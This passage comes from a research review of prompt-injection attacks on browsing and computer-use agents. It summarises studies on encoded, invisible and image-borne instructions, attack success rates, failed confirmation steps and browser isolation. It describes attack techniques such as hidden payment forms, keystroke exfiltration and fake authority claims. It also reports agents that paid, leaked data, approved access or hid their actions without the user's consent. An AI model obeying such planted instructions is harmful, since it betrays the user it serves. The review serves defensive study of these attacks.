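Two studies of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a chat model give a forbidden answer, fit that account. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) obtained harmful answers to an average of 73.6% of requests written as mathematics problems, compared with about 1% of the same requests in plain words. In *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split harmful requests between text and images. They report success rates of 81.82% on GPT-4.1-nano and 96.97% on Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct, and that none of three kinds of filter caught the requests.

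These rates don't carry over to agents that read web pages. In a jailbreak, the user, whom the model is supposed to help, supplies the encoded request and asks the model to solve it. A formula on the soup page comes with no such request, and an agent looking for ingredients has no reason to work it out. The studies also measured harmful text, whereas an attack on an agent tries to cause an action, which may be harmless in itself. No model has learned to refuse to click a blue link, so the notation has no refusal to get around. The agent needs to recognise instead that the instruction came from the wrong source.

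Mismatched generalisation could still apply to that kind of recognition. Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside content, but if the training examples are all sentences, the training may not extend to formulas and pictures. This is plausible, but neither jailbreak study tested it. In Ye and colleagues' role-confusion experiments, a passage's style outweighed its label, which suggests the opposite effect. A bare formula doesn't sound much like a user or the model's own reasoning, so a model might understand it but be less likely to obey it than a well-written sentence.

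### Invisible characters, hints and tools

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) varied how much help a model got with decoding hidden instructions. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with an obvious correct answer, and hid in each an instruction to reply with a different word. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character in digital text, includes characters that take up no space on a screen. Graves used these to encode the instructions either as binary code or with an obsolete set of invisible equivalents for ordinary letters.

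Graves also varied whether the model could run Python code and what hint the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, contained. In some runs there was no hint. In others the prompt stated that certain characters contained a hidden instruction, or gave the full decoding rules. A final variant combined the full rules with a more aggressive instruction that told the model to ignore everything before it. Five models produced 8,308 answers, including answers to control questions without hidden text. An answer counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden word and not the correct one.

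| Model | Complied without code tool | Complied with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

With the tool, a model could write a short program to translate the characters, so it no longer had to recognise the pattern itself. But these averages combine runs with and without hints, and the hints accounted for most of the difference. Without a hint or a tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, it reached 98% to 100% in some combinations.

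The low figures are the relevant ones for web pages because a stranger who writes a page can't edit the operator's system prompt. Graves makes the same distinction and treats the high figures as a measure of what models can decode when told how. A stranger could put the decoding rules on the page itself, but a text filter could then detect them, and Graves didn't test this approach.

Compliance also depended on which encoding was used with which model. With the tool and a hint about the characters, Claude Opus 4 complied in every run with the invisible letters but in only 48% to 68% of runs with the binary code. GPT-5.2 complied in about 70% of runs with the binary code and almost never with the letters. Graves suspects, but did not check, that the companies' software divides such characters into tokens differently. The aggressive wording lowered compliance for Opus and GPT-5.2 but raised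 it for Sonnet, from 43.7% to 59.6%.

The scoring counts a model that decoded the instruction and ignored it the same as one that never noticed it, so the low figures may understate how often models recovered the text. The hidden characters were also in the user's question, as NVIDIA's puzzle was in the user's message, and the models had no web page to read.

Invisible characters are far easier to filter than a rebus because software can search for their codes and remove them without interpreting the text. It has to be selective, since some Indic scripts and many emoji need zero-width characters to display properly.

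### The same instruction in image, text or both

When an agent receives both a screenshot and a text outline, an attacker may be able to write in both. *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what using both adds to an attack. It tested agents on an emulated Android phone in 108 cases, pairing each of nine ordinary tasks, such as sending an email or adding a contact, with 12 attacker goals. The agents always received both the screen image and the text description of the interface, while the attacker's instruction appeared in the image, in the text or in both. Software checked the state of the phone after every action, so an attack counted as successful only if the attacker's goal was achieved.

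Wang and colleagues ran the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the tasks. Putting the instruction in both places repeats it, and repetition alone might have an effect, so they also tried putting it twice in the same place.

| Where the instruction appeared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Image, twice | 27.8% |
| Text, once | 68.8% |
| Text, twice | 72.9% |
| Image and text, once each | 85.4% |

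Repetition alone made little difference, but combining image and text worked better than using either one. In 30 of the 108 cases, the attack failed with each form alone but succeeded with both. Wang and colleagues read those runs and concluded that the image tied the instruction to the current screen while the text made it easy to act on. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the runs don't test it separately.

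These percentages may not be comparable, for two reasons. First, the paper also reports 85.4% for its full attack, which adds false claims of authority and wording that makes the instruction seem like the next step of the task. If the combined condition included those additions, comparing it with image or text alone isn't fair. Second, the image figure may come from a different set of tasks. Four tasks with 12 goals each make 48 runs, and 68.8%, 72.9% and 85.4% correspond to 33, 35 and 41 of them. No whole number out of 48 gives 27.8%, but 30 out of 108 does.

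If the gap between image and text is anywhere near that large, it matters for filters. An instruction that appears only in the image gets past a text filter, but in this test it was by far the weakest. Adding it to the text made the attack stronger but also put it where a filter could find it. *MobileInject* uses only plain-language instructions, with no rebuses, formulas or other symbolic encoding. An instruction that the model first had to decode might do worse in either place.

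### Mathematics and pictures on a live page

No published study appears to test mathematics and page visuals together in a live browsing agent. The experiments with encoded instructions put them in the user's message, and the experiment that combined image and text used ordinary sentences on a phone.

Two recent studies of web agents examine closely related visual attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares agents that receive only a screenshot with agents that also receive a numbered list of the page's clickable elements, and it covers defences that act on the prompt, the content or the action. In its example, a pop-up contains a plain-English invitation to sign in, with a link that leads to malware. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) traces the effect of manipulated images through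 to the browser's action. These images change which item on the page the agent selects, so the model has no instruction to decode.

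## From a recovered instruction to an action without the user

A model that has worked out what a row of pictures means still has to act on it, and the agent's software has to let the action through. An attack with an obfuscated instruction therefore depends on four events in a row, and its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(passes filter) × P(recovered) × P(obeyed) × P(action not blocked)

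Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. P(obeyed), for instance, is the share of instructions the model follows among those that passed the filter and that the model recovered. The product is therefore exact even if the steps influence one another, which they probably do. A text filter removes the most command-like sentences, so the model may be less likely to follow the ones that get through.

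The numbers in this table are invented to show how the factors combine.

| Form of the instruction | Passes filter | Recovered | Obeyed | Not blocked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Obfuscated | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

Obfuscation makes this instruction 4.5 times as likely to pass the filter but only 1.5 times as likely to succeed, because the model sometimes fails to decode it and is less likely to follow it when it does. Small changes at these later steps would reverse the ranking. If the model recovered 30% of the obfuscated instructions instead of half, their success rate would be 2.7%, slightly below plain text. If it recovered half but obeyed only one in ten, the rate would be 2.25%. With no filter, plain text would succeed 15% of the time and obfuscated text 5%. Encoding an instruction helps the attacker only if the filter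 blocks enough plain-text instructions to outweigh the losses at the later steps.

The product describes a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for one type of agent. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 of them would almost always include a success, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

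### Why a model obeys what it has read

Models often read an instruction without following it. In Zhao and colleagues' web test, Gemini 3 Flash acted on only 6% of the hidden phrases it had read, and GPT-4o on 12%. Those phrases were short. A longer text can give the model a reason to act, and the most effective reason seems to be that the action is part of the user's task.

Hossen (2026) tested this in *The Agent Clicks Approve* with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page described the export as blocked until someone cleared an access review, and linked to a consent screen, where pressing a button gives an outside program access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any setup tasks listed in a guide, and the guide supplied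 an outside address that would receive the account's billing events. The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs without a defence, and attempted it in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the attack.

The note presented the approval as a step towards what the user wanted, rather than telling the agent to ignore its user. Wording and placement mattered too. On another version of the pages, a less direct note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs and on the older GPT-5.4 in none of 10. Hossen's agents received the page as text, and the notes were in plain English. It is hard to explain with three pictures why a billing summary requires an access review, so an encoded instruction probably loses much of the advantage of appearing to serve the user's task. It loses less if the action fits the task without explanation, as lemons fit a list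 of soup ingredients.

Apparent authority also makes a model more likely to obey. Jones and colleagues built a fake travel site with a comment from a user named "Booking", who invited readers to book a cabin through a link. The agent followed the link to a malicious site and prepared to act there, although only the name connected the comment with the company. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from September 2026, describes something similar in chat, where testers often claimed to be "debugging" or to be administrators, and the agents regularly complied.

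The testers typed directly to the agents, so their results don't show how agents treat such claims on a web page. Attackers may have more success with pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low model failure rates on injections typed into the chat and higher ones on injections that arrive through tools and outside content. But a formula doesn't include a sender's name or job title. An attacker could add one in ordinary words, but a text filter can read those.

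Models also tend to solve the problems they meet. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, noticed this in 2025 while testing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, he describes how readily it clicked links and how actively it tried to help when a page presented a problem. This tendency makes models more likely to decode encoded instructions, since an encoding is itself a problem to solve. It may not make them follow those instructions, though. A model can report what a rebus means and return to its task. NVIDIA's sliding puzzle, which ended with a deleted file, shows that a model may also carry out the instruction it decodes, at least when the puzzle comes from its user.

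### From the model's output to a change on the computer

Even if the model obeys, its output still has to become an action that works. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attacks fail at this stage. The researchers optimised an image to make a model output a particular terminal command, then added the image to web pages. The image contains no instruction to decode, so the study provides little evidence of how often models recover obfuscated instructions, but the steps after the model's output are the same.

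The researchers combined 15 attacker goals, such as copying a private file or stopping a service, with two web pages, four harmless user tasks and five models. The model produced the command in 507 of the 600 resulting cases (84.5%). The parser, the software that converts the model's output into actions, recognised the intended action in 282 (47.0%). The computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 122 (20.3%). The three stages therefore succeeded in 84.5%, 55.6% and 43.3% of the cases that reached them.

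| Model | Command in output | Recognised as action | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS produced the attacker's command every time but never achieved the attacker's goal, because it misclicked or repeated the same actions. A test that counts only what the model writes would have ranked it as the most dangerous of the five models. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page, Aguvis often wrote explanations or malformed commands, and the two Qwen models tended to drift back to the user's task. Most of these failures look like a lack of skill rather than caution, so attacks on more capable agents might fail less often in these ways. However, the larger of the two Qwen models was harder to hijack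 than the smaller one.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because Liu and colleagues optimised each image on the same model they then attacked, and all the user tasks already involved opening a terminal. In a separate check, the image produced the command in 11 of 12 runs at its original position and in none of 96 runs at eight positions around it. The models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Part of the first drop may be unrelated to the parser, because the paper in one place describes the output measure as an offline test, done before the image appeared on a live page.

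In one successful run, the agent copied the file for the attacker and then went back to installing the software its user had asked for. The user would have found the task done and had no reason to suspect that anything else had happened.

### Why a confirmation step may not fire

Many agents ask the user to approve a risky action before taking it. Like other checks on the action, this step should work however the instruction was written. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists refusals, monitoring and confirmation before critical actions among the agent's safeguards. For a later version based on its o3 model, OpenAI describes a monitor that checks the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects suspicious activity, and a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, contrasts the approval steps of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent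 with Perplexity's Comet, which continues on its own once the user starts it.

Jones and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, found that computer-use agents typically rely on the model's judgement of whether an action is sensitive, rather than a fixed rule, to decide when to pause for approval. A page that misleads the model about what to do can therefore also mislead it about whether to ask. The model may mistake a risky action for a routine one, or accept a reason not to ask. It may also carry out a harmful plan in small steps, none of which seems to need approval.

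The team's 2025 tests of Operator include examples of each. In one, the user asked Operator to open a blog and summarise the latest post. The researchers had lined up the page's only visible button, "Enter the blog", with a hidden payment form from another site. Operator clicked it and submitted a simulated payment from the user's logged-in session without asking, since nothing on the screen suggested a payment. In another test, a forum post disguised as a helpful tip led the agent to install a web-based text editor and save some files. Those files changed how the computer opened spreadsheets, so it ran the attacker's code when the agent later opened one. Phrases such as "you don't need to ask" and a claim to have a motor impairment also led the agent to skip confirmations.

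Jones and colleagues reported the problems to OpenAI, which has since added mitigations. After the spreadsheet attack, OpenAI strengthened the agent's isolated environment, blocked access to sensitive folders and filtered the creation of files that could make lasting changes. The researchers reproduced the same kinds of weakness in other, unnamed agents. They give no success rates, so the tests show that such failures can happen but not how often.

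Rehberger's case shows how an agent can leak data before a confirmation step is triggered. He found that Operator had three kinds of safeguard. It could ask the user to watch what it was doing, ask a question in the chat, or show a separate dialog, which typically appeared when it moved between websites. The dialog usually gave only a generic warning, so the user had to guess which content was suspect. When Rehberger tried to make Operator press an "Update" button, it nearly always asked first, but it hardly ever asked before typing. A web page can send each typed character to its owner immediately, before anyone presses a button. Rehberger put plain-text instructions in a public post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Operator followed them to a site where he was logged in, copied his private email address and typed it into a page that captured text this way.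 On Booking.com, the same method leaked a home address and phone number.

Rehberger reported this to OpenAI about three weeks before he published it. The demonstrations worked fairly reliably until about a week before publication, then stopped working. OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed. His earlier attempts had sometimes set off the monitor, but refined versions often worked when he returned a few days later. In July 2025 OpenAI released a new agent that combined Operator's browser with other tools and expanded its controls, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser with a newly trained model and further safeguards, after its own automated testing had found a new class of injections. The Decoder reports that the company accepts it may never eliminate such attacks completely.

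When an agent does ask for confirmation, the protection depends on the person who answers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that users often didn't notice when their attention to an agent had lapsed. Even a careful user may lack the evidence to judge an action, because the necessary information may not be in the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, the prompt "Add lemons?" looks the same whether the idea came from the recipe or from a stranger's row of pictures.

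The agent may even answer a consent request meant for the user. The consent screen in Hossen's experiment exists so that the account holder can decide who gets access, but browser-use agents approved access themselves in all 53 undefended consent runs. They did so even though the screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". In ten of those runs, the page also included an instruction to review the request first. Hossen then added an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt stating that only the user's task could authorise access and that page text was untrusted. The agent still approved access in 7 of 10 runs.

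### What the agent can reach

The damage from an obeyed instruction depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read a recipe and edit a shopping list can at worst ruin the list, while one that shares the user's browser can reach every account the user is logged in to.

Ordinary browsers limit such damage with the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or controlling another's content, even when both appear on the same page. An agent can carry information across this boundary by reading one site and typing into another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examines how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handle this problem. The two University of Washington researchers tested the browsers in January and February 2026 on websites they had built. The table lists OpenAI's Atlas twice because its Agent Mode behaves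 differently.

| Browser and agent | Reads another site's content embedded in the page | Types into a page at the user's request | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard | no | with permission | with permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |
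| Brave Leo | no | no | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

Agents can have similar entries for different reasons. Firefox gives its agent only the text of the outer page, so no instruction can make that agent type anything. Claude for Chrome can type, but it refused because its model recognised instructions embedded in web content. A better-written injection might succeed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in browsers of this kind, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

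The researchers demonstrated a complete data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where one part of a page obtained content belonging to another site. Gemini, Claude and Comet met the conditions for the attack, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them and did not try to develop sophisticated ones. Their basic test also favored the attacker, because the user's prompt told the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined their report because it contained no full end-to-end injection. The agents still differed in their access, which in some cases went well beyond reading embedded content. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen displayed as dots, and Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside pages.

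In all seven browsers, the agent could access pages as the logged-in user, although in Atlas's Agent Mode the user had to turn this on. Logging out, or using a separate account for the agent, removes much of what an attacker could steal. Developers can also restrict which sites an agent may visit. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks, and Google limits its agent to sites related to the task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not determine how it decides which sites are related. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

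Permissions can also be narrower than a whole site. Hossen had the service that receives a request compare it with what the user's task had named, such as a particular program and account. The agents sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs with this check, and the service rejected every one. The service accepted all 73 requests that the user's task had named. To make this comparison, the service must know what the task authorised, which Hossen's test system supplied directly. The check also doesn't correct what the agent tells the user. In 49 of the 53 consent runs with the check, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the access review, so a trusting user could still have completed the attack by hand.

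Isolation limits the effects of commands that the agent runs. In Microsoft's spreadsheet test, the attacker's code ran inside a container, a closed environment separate from the user's computer. In its September 2026 advice, based on six months of attacking agents, NVIDIA calls such an environment essential for any agent that can run commands. It also recommends restricting who may use the agent, blocking all outgoing connections except those the task requires, and keeping passwords and access keys out of the agent's environment. These controls have to operate outside the model, because NVIDIA's testers routinely got around both safety instructions in prompts and second models used as judges.

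NVIDIA reports no success rates, and most of the agents were chat assistants inside companies. Where outgoing connections were restricted, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. The testers still obtained credentials, because the agent could read them and repeated them in the chat.

Network restrictions are harder to apply to an agent whose job is to browse. A list of two permitted sites is enough for copying soup ingredients into a shopping list, and it would have stopped Operator from typing an email address into a stranger's page. An agent that compares holiday prices across the web can't work with such a short list.

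## How often obfuscated instructions work

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a public competition that produced a large set of measured attacks on AI agents. The results include a success rate for encoded text, but that rate is weak evidence of how well encoding works because the organisers didn't design the competition to test it. In a smaller 2025 study that compared encoded instructions with plain versions of the same instructions, the plain versions worked more often.

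### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran the competition with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Each participant picked a scenario and one of 13 models, whose names the website disguised, and wrote text for a place an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a product review, a code comment or an advertisement. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved computer-use agents working from screenshots. The success rates for each model exclude four scenarios from a pilot round.

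An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed what had happened. Software checked the action by comparing the agent's tool calls or clicks with the target. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it showed any awareness of the injected text, with a pass mark of 7. Both checks applied in 32 scenarios, only the action check in 7, and only the reply check in 2.

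After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those submitted. The published rates use all attempts as the denominator, so a successful attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

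The concealment condition lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the conditions on its reply in only about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met them in about a quarter of the cases where it acted, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it acted in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant for irreversible actions such as some payments, because the user loses the money even if the agent's reply discloses the payment.

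The overall attack success rate was 4.82% for tool-calling agents, 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable in computer use (16.2%) than in tool calling (8.9%), as was Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% and 0.6%). The computer-use scenarios excluded three of the 13 models because they couldn't process images.

### One attempt and many attempts

Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 325 per scenario if spread evenly over the 37 scenarios counted. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 of the 37 (35%) did. As with the repeated attempts in Anthropic's own test, some cases were evidently much harder to attack than others, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular task.

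The rates that developers publish are hard to compare with these because they often count something else. The Anthropic figures that VentureBeat reported in February 2026 give the chance of at least one success within a number of attempts, which with safeguards was 57.1% by the 200th. A success rate of 0.5% per attempt would produce a similar figure, about 63%, over 200 independent attempts. The tasks, attacks and safeguards also differed. The competition's organisers asked providers to switch off any filters and classifiers that normally protect their models, so the competition measured how well the models resist injection on their own. A deployed product with filters could do better.

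The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. An attack that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on that model at least half the time, but far from always. The competition judged each attempt only once, so chance influenced many individual results. Attacks that had succeeded against robust models also transferred well to other models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus.

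### What the rate for encoded text measures

To compare the participants' methods, the organisers used language models to derive a list of 27 strategies and label every attempt with the ones it used. The table shows seven of these strategies.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning, written as if by the model | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake markup that seems to end one part of the input | 56,603 | 4.0% |
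| Fake messages from user and assistant | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Encoded or obfuscated text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| Impersonating the user or an authority | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Giving words a new meaning | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Switching to another language | 1,550 | 1.9% |

Encoded text did slightly worse than fake conversation messages and slightly better than the competition's overall rate. Even if every attempt were independent, a gap of 0.3 percentage points between groups of this size would be barely distinguishable from chance. The attempts were not independent, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity and many tried variations of one idea repeatedly.

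The two groups also overlap, because each attempt received about four labels on average. An encoded text that also contained fake messages counts in both rows, so some encoded attempts may have succeeded because of their other features. Isolating the effect of encoding would require running the same attack with and without it, on the same model and in the same scenario, but participants chose their own models and scenarios. The encoded attempts faced harder targets if participants turned to encoding mainly after plain text had failed, and their success rate reflects participants' skill if the more skilled ones favored encoding.

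The category is also broad, covering Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), unusual or invisible Unicode characters, and text hidden by a page's styling. Hidden styling doesn't change the words the model receives, so it involves no decoding. Translation, which the PIAtlas taxonomy counts as obfuscation, has its own row here with a much lower rate. The category's description doesn't mention mathematical notation or pictures, and participants submitted their attacks as text, so the 3.4% can't be taken as the success rate of a rebus or a formula.

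The filters were switched off in this set-up, so encoding couldn't provide its main benefit, which is getting past them. Ten of the 13 models also ran with extended reasoning disabled, which probably made decoding harder. Encoded text still appeared in about 9% of attempts, far below the 69% that PIAtlas, using a broader definition, found in an email contest with live defences.

The attacks that worked most widely were written in readable language. The organisers searched the successful attacks for groups of near-identical texts that worked in several scenarios. The largest group was 63 attacks in which a single participant told the agent that it was in a simulation and offered it a fake control panel. These attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Another group of 18 attacks decorated a list of readable rules with lines and emoji. The search compared texts by meaning, so it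 may have missed encoded versions of a common attack.

### Plain and encoded versions of the same instruction

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) makes the direct comparison that the competition lacks. The researchers built an agent that could search a company's internal documents and fetch the text of web pages, then asked it to summarise a blog post. White text on a white background in the post told the agent to look up a confidential project detail and send it to an outside server. They counted an attack as successful if the server received the detail.

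The researchers tested 89 attack texts, many of them known since 2023, each in its original form and in 11 altered versions. Some alterations reworded, shortened or translated the text. Others encoded it in Base64, binary digits or emoji, or inserted invisible characters. The researchers ran each version once on each of 28 models, for a total of nearly 30,000 runs.

The unaltered texts had the highest success rate, just over 12%, followed by a version that added terminal control codes before the original words, also just over 12%. Success fell as the changes became larger, and the Base64, binary and emoji versions all did worse than the plain text. According to Rall and colleagues, no model decoded the binary version. The average success rate across all twelve versions was about 7.5%.

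A few models dominate these averages. Grok 4 followed the instruction in 72.4% of its runs and accounts for about a third of all successes. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, had rates that round to zero. If a model ignores the plain instruction, its results can't show whether encoding makes a difference, so the comparison depends mainly on the more vulnerable models. Many of the 28 models were also small or already old in 2025.

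The task was also hard to carry out from an encoded instruction, because the agent had to decode a web address exactly and put the confidential detail in the right place.

Rall and colleagues take the poor results for Base64 as a sign that models now detect it reliably. Their measure can't confirm this, because it records only whether the data arrived. A model would get the same score whether it failed to decode the text, decoded it and refused, or took it for meaningless characters. Graves's study of invisible characters had the same limitation.

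The agent had no filter in front of it. Rall and colleagues argue that altered versions of an instruction become useful once a system adds a filter, but they didn't test this.

### Readable instructions on the screen

*VPI-Bench* tests instructions that are visible on the rendered page and written in ordinary words. Cao and colleagues built copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and added instructions in pop-ups, chat messages or emails. The same words are in each page's HTML, so a text filter could read them as easily as the agent could.

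The benchmark counts an attack as attempted if the agent starts on the attacker's task, and as completed if the agent finishes it. Three language models voted on each case. The votes matched human judgements 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

Each cell of the table gives the attempted rate followed by the completed rate, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the range across all six browser-use models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7.

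| Platform | Sonnet 3.5, computer use | Sonnet 3.7, computer use | Sonnet 3.7, browser use | Six browser-use models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6% / 4.4% | 47.8% / 31.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 73.7–100% |
| Booking.com | 17.8% / 12.2% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 100% / 98.3% | 98.3–100% / 75.4–98.3% |
| BBC News | 1.1% / 0% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 100% / 96.5% | 94.7–100% / 49.1–96.5% |
| Messenger | 53.9% / 51.3% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 23.3–86.7% / 16.7–76.7% |
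| Email | 46.2% / 44.9% | 38.5% / 37.2% | 41.7% / 36.7% | 41.7–56.7% / 30.0–50.0% |

On Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, the browser-use agents almost always started the attacker's task and usually finished it. The computer-use agents, which ran on Anthropic's own software, did both much less often. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's protections, which include training against injections and an extra layer of defence in its software. The results for Sonnet 3.7 support this on the three sites with pop-ups, where the model was far more vulnerable in the browser-use software than in Anthropic's. On Messenger, however, it was less vulnerable in the browser-use software. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, since the computer-use cases required access to local files or commands. Some of the groups were also small, and the browser-use results for Messenger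 fit a set of only ten cases.

Agents often attempted far more attacks than they completed. GPT-4o started the attacker's task in 94.7% of the BBC cases but finished it in only 49.1%. An unfinished attack can still cause harm. If the attacker wants a file copied and then deleted, an agent that only copies it has still leaked it.

How well the instruction fitted the user's task mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro started the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user asked it to summarise them. The attacker's tasks on this platform resembled replying much more than summarising. This suggests that an encoded instruction might be much less effective if the attacker can't explain its relevance.

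These rates are much higher than the competition's, but the difference doesn't mean that visual attacks are many times more effective. *VPI-Bench* uses a fixed set of finished attacks, while the competition's rate includes every failed experiment by participants. *VPI-Bench* also doesn't require the agent to conceal the attack in its reply. Most of its models came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and Sonnet 3.7 was the newer of its two computer-use models.

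### Plain text presented as help

An attacker can also phrase the instruction as advice instead of a command. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, built a website about European cities and posted comments on it for visiting agents to read. The comments presented the attacker's goal as a way to do the user's task better. One comment said the page was out of date and linked to an "updated" version.

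The researchers tested four agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, OpenOperator and Do Browser. Their attacks had nine kinds of goals, such as getting the agent to give a false summary, stop its task, upload a local file or turn on the user's camera. The researchers report success rates of 80% to 100% across these goals. That range doesn't show how many runs each goal had, so it is better evidence that such comments can work than of how often they work.

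In one test, the user asked Do Browser, which runs inside the user's own browser, for a summary, and it joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on. It wrote in its reasoning that this would "get a better summary". In another, Operator left the city website for an outside news site because of a comment that the page was deprecated. Operator also posted an embarrassing comment from the user's account after the user had told it to handle the task "end-to-end" while they were away. Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to get Operator to post anything without asking first when the user left out that phrase.

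Most of these instructions contained no encoding, although the researchers put some of them into images. OpenOperator, for instance, read an instruction in an image and refreshed the page until its browser crashed. That instruction was written in ordinary words, so the agent didn't have to decode it.

Hossen's note about a blocked export worked the same way and succeeded in every undefended run. A filter can read the full text of such a note, but a recommendation to visit a newer page resembles thousands of harmless sentences on the web. The attacker therefore gets some of the benefit of encoding without the risk that the model fails to decode the message. A trained classifier or a check on the agent's action might still catch the attack.

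### What attackers use on the open web

Laboratory tests show what can work but not what attackers actually do. In the same week of April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published results from searches of the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared them.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Its Gemini model then judged whether each suspicious text belonged on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, since articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

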